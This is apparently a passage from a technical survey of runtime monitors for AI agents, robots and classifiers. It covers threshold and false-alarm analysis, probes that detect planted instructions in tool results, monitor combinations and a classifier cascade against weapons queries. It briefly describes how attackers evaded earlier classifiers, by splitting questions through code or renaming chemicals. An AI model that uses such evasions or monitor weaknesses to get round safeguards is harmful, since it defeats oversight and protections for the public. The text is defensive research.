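Gao tested an agent based on a small Qwen model by giving it a tool result that contained a planted instruction. A monitor read the activations just before the agent's next action and predicted whether the agent would carry the instruction out. Gao ran each case ten times and set thresholds on separate cases. A monitor that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

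This can happen because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a usable monitor has to work at a strict one. Suppose six of 100 clean cases score above 0.95, the other 94 score 0.1, and every bad case scores 0.9. The AUROC is 0.94, because a random bad case outscores a random clean one 94% of the time. But a threshold that flags at most five clean cases has to be above 0.95, so it misses every bad case. Gao also found the reverse in one case, where a training change lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but improved both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate at the 10% setting.

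Thresholds can also fail when the new cases differ from the ones used to set them. For two other monitors in the planted-instruction test, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that the 18.7% result would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Most tests count false alarms per step, but an interruption affects the whole task. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has about a 40% chance of at least one. Gao therefore counts false alarms per case, and a case has one if the monitor raised an alarm during any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. Because a case can include several attempts, a company whose agent tries each task only once would need a separate test.

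Setting a strict threshold also takes more clean data than builders may have. The conformal method described earlier needs only 19 trusted runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, but it guarantees that rate only on average over possible sets of runs. Gao requires 95% confidence that the particular threshold keeps to the limit. If the builder sets the threshold at the highest of $m$ clean scores, the chance that more than 5% of new clean cases will exceed it is $0.95^m$, which falls below 5% only when $m$ is at least 59. In a test with an agent that used a web browser, Gao had 23 independent clean cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor had no threshold despite an AUROC of 0.87.

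Adding activations to a text-based monitor did improve detection in two simpler tests. Detection rose from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting on inputs that described high-stakes situations, and from 61% to 72% on predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The planted-instruction result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and it included only 38 bad cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set.

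### Interventions that spoil good runs

Even an accurate alarm can do harm if the agent reacts badly to the interruption. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

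They ran the same tasks with and without interventions. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without them, $r$ the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and $b$ the share of successes that they break. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,b,$$

which is positive only if $p > b/(r+b)$. An agent that seldom fails has few runs to rescue and many to spoil.

On questions that required combining several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 53.3%. The predictor was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax-M2.1 (AUROC 0.90), but this can't explain such a large drop. The agents differed mainly in how they handled the interruption.

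Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often changed its strategy, which led to more interventions until the system had used all three allowed per run. Agents frequently failed to recover, even with many steps left. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% when the trained predictor triggered interventions at its usual threshold, and 49% when the system intervened at random steps at the same rate. Intervening only after the fifth step raised it to 53%, but not intervening at all was still better.

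Interventions helped a little with a model that failed most tasks. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, so the failure rate had to be above $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, for interventions to help. The pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, and in the full test, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

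Better prediction would not have changed the results much. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that if the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success on the question-answering tasks would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. The second figure assumes a perfect judge, but the judge couldn't disrupt runs because it would see them only after they finished.

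The interventions were crude. A specific correction might work better than a general warning, but the one attempt to test this gave mixed results. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the suspected problem, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54%, still below its 57% without interventions. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### The same risk can call for different responses

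Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing. A stronger model could still rescue the first, so it should take over. In the second, the agent has already destroyed something it needs, so the run should end. A monitor that reports only the chance of failure gives both runs the same score, so no threshold on that score can trigger the right action for each.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents on simulated household tasks to the same point and compared three responses: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of situations and quitting in 48%. Situations that called for handing over and those that called for quitting were mixed together across the whole range of predicted risk.

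Calibration, which adjusts scores to match actual failure rates, can't separate them. It might turn a score of 0.9 into 0.7 and a score of 0.8 into 0.5, but the order stays the same, so if the threshold is adjusted to match, the monitor flags exactly the same runs. In one test, calibration reduced the error in the agent's confidence scores from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average loss from choosing the wrong response, called regret, stayed at 0.318.

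Changing what the monitor learned to predict made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues kept the same inputs and the same kind of model, but trained it on how well a handover would turn out instead of on whether the agent would fail. Regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They then tested a controller trained on the outcomes of different responses in 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model:

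| When the system hands over | Share of runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| When the trained controller selects it | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

This kind of training needs tasks that researchers can replay, which rules out most work with real customers or money. The benefit also depends on the response to an alarm being useful. Gains were small on mathematics and question-answering tasks, where the only response was for the same model to check its own answer. The agents in the main tests were small models from 2024, which a stronger model could often rescue.

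Programming agents can often restart easily, so acting on early alarms can be worthwhile. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts runs that look unpromising. The system used 14.6% to 20.4% less text at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a rate that would have lost money for the simulated robot. But a restart helps only if the agent was unlucky. If the task is beyond the model, a second attempt will probably fail too, and switching to a stronger model makes more sense. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging alarms by whether the response fixes the failure, and comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts so that a monitor doesn't get credit for successes that came only from trying twice.

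### Early alarms and late alarms

An alarm on an input comes before the agent acts, so it leaves the most time to respond, but it is often wrong. An alarm on an action comes later and is more specific. Which alarm is more useful depends on whether someone can still stop or undo the harm when the later one arrives.

Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 emails, and ten of them lead to a wrong payment of €2,000. A monitor on incoming email flags eight of those ten, along with 100 harmless emails. A monitor on payments also flags eight of the ten, but only five correct payments. Checking an alarm costs €10 of staff time. The table shows what each arrangement saves after the cost of the checks:

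| When the alarm comes | The bank can recall a payment for €50 | Payments are final |
|---|---|---|
| When the email arrives | €14,920 | €14,920 |
| When the agent proposes the payment, before it goes out | €15,870 | €15,870 |
| After the payment has gone out | €15,470 | −€130 |

Checking a payment just before it goes out works best, whether or not the payment can be reversed. An alarm after the payment beats the early alarm if payments are reversible, because needing fewer checks saves more than the recall fees. If payments are final, the later alarm is useless and the early one is far better. With wrong payments of €100 instead of €2,000, the email alarm would lose €280 because the checks would cost more than the errors.

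An action monitor usually has the advantage when the system can hold an action until someone has checked it, as with bank transfers, file deletions and outgoing email. This is harder with a moving robot, where the harmful action may be a slightly loose grip that looks normal at the time. In the RESCUE simulations, when a failed run involved a dropped object, the last chance to save the run by continuing typically came 34 steps before the drop. An alarm on the drop itself would have been very specific but too late to save the run this way.

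Early alarms also make sense when harm can't be undone and there is no single action to hold. If an agent reads a confidential file and its contents gradually influence many later messages, blocking any one message won't help much. It may be better to put up with false alarms before the agent opens the file. In Vasudev and colleagues' question-answering tasks, by contrast, waiting a few steps did almost no harm, and early interventions did the damage.

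Most reported incidents with AI agents seem to cause reversible harm or none. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, and a language model sorted them by severity. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% a loss that was hard to recover from, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. The posts are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of irreversible harm could be lower. A late alarm would be enough for many of these incidents, but the few irreversible or critical ones could account for most of the total damage.

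A system can respond to an early alarm without stopping the agent. If a programming agent opens a suspicious file, the system could save a copy of the project and let the agent continue. A false alarm then wastes some disk space. If the agent later deletes the wrong files, the system can restore them from the copy, even if the second alarm comes after the deletion.

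## What is gained by combining monitors, and what does it cost?

The company with the payment agent could run one monitor on incoming email and another on outgoing payments. It then has to decide what happens when only one of them raises an alarm. Three arrangements are common:

- Under an any-alarm rule, the system intervenes if at least one monitor raises an alarm. Sentinel does this with its consistency score and its video judge, and the rule would also suit VLA-FAIL's two scores, which tend to respond to different failures.
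- Under an agreement rule, the system intervenes only if several monitors raise an alarm.
- In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every case and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive monitor for a decision.

### How errors combine

Suppose each of the company's monitors detects 80% of bad payments and raises false alarms on 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad payment 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the any-alarm rule detects 96%. But only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of good payments pass both monitors, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. The agreement rule detects only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of bad payments, but its false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

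Real monitors often share errors. For example, a badly scanned invoice could mislead both of them. Suppose the payment monitor gives the same verdict as the email monitor in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. Both then miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of bad payments. The same calculation gives the other figures in the middle row:

| Errors | Any alarm: detected | Any alarm: false alarms | Agreement: detected | Agreement: false alarms |
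|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96% | 9.75% | 64% | 0.25% |
| Half shared | 88% | 7.4% | 72% | 2.6% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

The more errors two monitors share, the more the pair behaves like a single monitor. Raising an alarm when either monitor does still misses the problems that both miss, and requiring both to agree still lets through the false alarms that both raise.

With more monitors, a vote can catch more bad payments than a single monitor and raise fewer false alarms. If four independent monitors each have the rates above, flagging a payment when at least two of them do detects 97.3% of bad payments with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. *VSCOUT* (2026) uses a two-of-four rule to find outliers in past records, but notes that two of its indicators tend to rise together. It therefore checks the false-alarm rate on normal data as well as using the formula.

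Under the any-alarm rule, the combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the monitors' separate rates, even when they share errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore divides a fixed allowance for false alarms among several monitors. If the company tolerates 5% in total, it can give each of its two monitors 2.5%. Each monitor then needs a higher threshold and detects less by itself. A single monitor also detects more when its threshold is lower, so a fair test compares a combination with the best single monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

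### Shared errors in two robot monitors

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combined two monitors for robots under an any-alarm rule. An image monitor judges from the camera picture whether the robot is failing now. A predictor estimates what the image monitor's internal summary of the scene will look like after the robot's next proposed movements, and scores that instead. In 150 runs of OpenVLA, half of which failed, the alarms overlapped like this:

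| Alarm from | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 41 | 6 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 |
| Image monitor only | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 |

The two monitors missed 13 of the same failures, compared with about 7 if their misses had been independent. Some dependence is to be expected because the predictor uses the image monitor's features and scoring rule.

The any-alarm rule detected 62 failures with 21 false alarms. The predictor alone detected 58 with 13, so adding the image monitor produced 4 more detections and 8 more false alarms. The same design did better with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. With π0, the image monitor alone detected 47 of 60 failures with 2 false alarms in 90 successful runs, and adding the predictor raised detections to 51 and false alarms to 3. Whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms depends on the break-even rate for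 the task.

The any-alarm rule also gives earlier warnings, because the agreement rule raises no alarm until the slower monitor does. Across several thresholds on OpenVLA, the average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run under the any-alarm rule and 53% under the agreement rule. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, so part of the gap comes from failures that the agreement rule missed.

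FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when its observation score and its action score are both high, because either one can rise during a successful run. The two scores aren't independent, so requiring both doesn't lower the guaranteed limit on false alarms below the limit for each score alone.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 81%, but its alarms came on average almost half a run after a language model's estimate of when the failure began. With π0, the delay was about 18% of the run.

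An agreement rule also misses whatever any one of its monitors misses. If the company acted only when both the email was unusual and the payment was suspicious, the agent could split a regular supplier's €8,000 invoice without causing an alarm. Under the any-alarm rule, the payment monitor could still raise one on its own.

### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested an any-alarm rule with three quite different monitors on their runway detector. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and ran the test on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that didn't match the correct box closely enough. By this strict standard, the network erred on 20.2% of the test pictures.

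The three checks ran one after another:

- The operating-conditions check reads the aircraft's position and attitude and ignores the picture. It rejects anything outside the planned approach, for example when the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles away or banked by more than 10 degrees.
- The novelty check compares the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge value with those of the training pictures.
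- The activation check tests whether the activations behind each detected runway fall inside boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

The researchers used three measures, each a share of all pictures. Safety gain is the share where the model made an error and the checks caught it, residual hazard is the share where the checks missed an error, and availability cost is the share where the checks rejected a correct output.

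| Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Operating conditions and novelty | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Operating conditions and activations | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Novelty and activations | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
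| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three checks caught nearly half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Independent checks would have caught errors in 10.2% of pictures and wrongly rejected 32.2%, which is close to what happened. Dario and colleagues see the way the gains add up as evidence that the checks complement each other.

But checks can be independent without being useful, because checks that rejected pictures at random would also be independent. Together, the three checks rejected 40.8% of the pictures and caught errors in 9.7% of all pictures. Rejecting as many at random would have caught almost as many errors, in about 8.2% of all pictures. Only the activation check was clearly better than chance by itself. It rejected 10.6% of pictures and caught errors in 4.0%, compared with 2.1% for random rejection.

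The error rate among accepted pictures follows a similar pattern, falling from 20.2% without checks to 18.1% with the activation check alone, which still accepts 89% of the pictures. Adding the operating-conditions and novelty checks lowers the error rate only to 17.7% and cuts the share of pictures accepted to 59%. In this test, those two checks reduced errors mainly by making the system use fewer pictures.

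There is still a case for the operating-conditions check, because engineers can verify its simple rules and the network was not designed to work outside those conditions. But Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

### The same checks on damaged pictures

In a second test, the researchers damaged the 2,212 pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. The operating-conditions check couldn't detect this, because the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same. The table gives four of the fifteen results for the other two checks, again as shares of all pictures:

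| Damage | Model errors | Novelty check: errors caught | Novelty check: correct outputs rejected | Activation check: errors caught | Activation check: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

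Under light noise, the novelty check caught every error because it rejected 99.8% of the pictures. From this, the crew can tell that something is wrong with the camera, but not which detections are wrong. The check is much more useful under heavy noise, where most of what it rejects is wrong. Under medium frosted blur, it missed most of the errors.

The activation check missed most errors in all four cases. Under heavy noise, it rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones, so the outputs it rejected were more likely to be correct than the ones it accepted. This is probably because the check examines the activations behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway.

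Dario and colleagues put the novelty check before the activation check, partly because the novelty check doesn't need the network's output. They also argue that damage to a picture disturbs the network's activations, and therefore any monitor that depends on them. The novelty check should remove clearly unusual pictures, leaving the activation check to make finer distinctions among ordinary ones.

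If the thresholds are fixed and an alarm from either check is enough to reject a picture, though, the system rejects the same pictures whichever check runs first. Running the novelty check first does save computation, because the network never has to process the pictures that check rejects.

### When should a robot hand over to a person?

In *ThriftyDAgger*, an influential earlier design, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) combined novelty with a direct estimate of failure. The robot could ask a person to take over when either score was high. They argued that novelty isn't enough, because some familiar situations are still difficult. A robot may have tried to thread a ring over a peg many times and still get the ring stuck.

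To measure novelty, the researchers trained five copies of the robot's control model on different samples of the demonstrations and measured how much their proposed actions differed. The score therefore depends on what the models would do as well as on the input. To measure risk, they trained another network to estimate the chance of reaching the goal and subtracted that estimate from 1. The estimate is reliable only near situations in its training data, so the monitor has to rely on the novelty score elsewhere.

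The person sets a budget for handover requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the system sets the threshold for each score so that about 1% of past situations exceed it. In the ring task, novelty triggered a handover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Each score was roughly within its budget, but together they triggered nearly twice as many handovers as the budget for one score allows.

The robot also learned from the person's corrections. To test whether both scores mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and counted how often the trained robot succeeded without help:

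| Handover triggered by | Ring on peg | Block stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

Part of this advantage may come from extra teaching. In the ring task, the person supplied about 4,150 corrective actions to the full version, 2,560 to the risk-only version, and 940 to the novelty-only version. When the trained robots could ask for help, the full version succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 for risk-only and 18 for novelty-only.

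The full version also did well with several robots at once. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and requested help 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10 requests with the next-best method that let robots ask for help.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that disagreement between copies of a model does not match well with when people step in. They give two examples from simulated driving. In one, a person intervened when the car in front suddenly turned, but the uncertainty score stayed low. In the other, the score triggered a request for help on a curve that the person thought the car could handle.

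Their method replaces the uncertainty score with one that predicts whether the expert would intervene. Training pushes the score toward −1 for the expert's actions and toward +1 for agent actions that differ enough from the expert's. As the agent learns to act like the expert, its scores fall and it asks for help less often.

After 2,000 steps of expert control in a driving simulator, agents trained with the new method succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. In a simple maze, the success rates were 63% and 42%, and the new method used about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000.

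These comparisons used trained models in place of human experts. During the initial demonstrations, the stand-in expert intervened whenever the agent's action differed enough from its own, which is what the new score learns to predict. People may intervene for other reasons, so the method could match their decisions less well. The two example drives are also weak evidence about people in general, but they show that an agent can need help in a familiar situation and may not need it in an uncertain one, which is a problem for any threshold based on uncertainty alone.

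### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

If a cheap monitor costs $c_1$ per case, an expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $q$ of all cases, a cascade costs on average

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Suppose a low-compute monitor flags 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while a high-compute monitor flags 90% and 1%. A cascade flags a request only if both monitors flag it. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful requests and 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1% of harmless ones.

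Shared errors are less of a problem here than under the any-alarm rule. If the first monitor, which uses less compute, flags everything the second would flag, the cascade gives the same results as the second monitor alone, 90% and 1%, but runs that monitor on only about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade misses any harmful request that the first monitor lets through, so builders set the first monitor's threshold to flag more requests.

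*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's previous system had separate classifiers for prompts and responses. Attackers got around it by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by telling the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". The response then looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Raising an alarm whenever either classifier flags something doesn't help if each half looks harmless alone, so Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together. This made monitoring 50% more expensive.

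The cascade brings the cost down in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the next stage.
2. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the prompt and the response so far. The system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, is too high.

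Averaging the monitors' scores takes into account how far each score is from the cutoff, which a rule requiring both monitors to flag an exchange ignores. If the cutoff is 0 and the probe's score is 3 while the classifier's is −1, the average is above the cutoff and the system refuses. The agreement rule would let the exchange through because the classifier's score is below the cutoff.

Anthropic ran the cascade for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. An alarm from the probe leads only to a closer check, so the probe can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

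| System | Computing cost relative to the previous system | Traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost formula explains most of the compute saved by the probe. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so its total is about 0.055, an eighth of the cascade's. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system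 would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The attack counts come from paid testers who tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as serious if it worked on more than five of them. The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate, with one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced only 1.7 on average, so the result is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. It is better evidence that Anthropic could cut the cost by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of protection.

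A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers supports combining a probe with a text classifier. Anthropic set every monitor and combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that they could be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while pairing two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the combinations' results, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked nearly as well.

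A cascade can also save computation on the most suspicious cases. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe's score alone settles a case when it is very high or very low. This suits a probe whose highest scores are almost always right. Anthropic's cascade checks every suspicious exchange a second time, which takes more computation but lets the text classifier correct false alarms that have very high probe scores.
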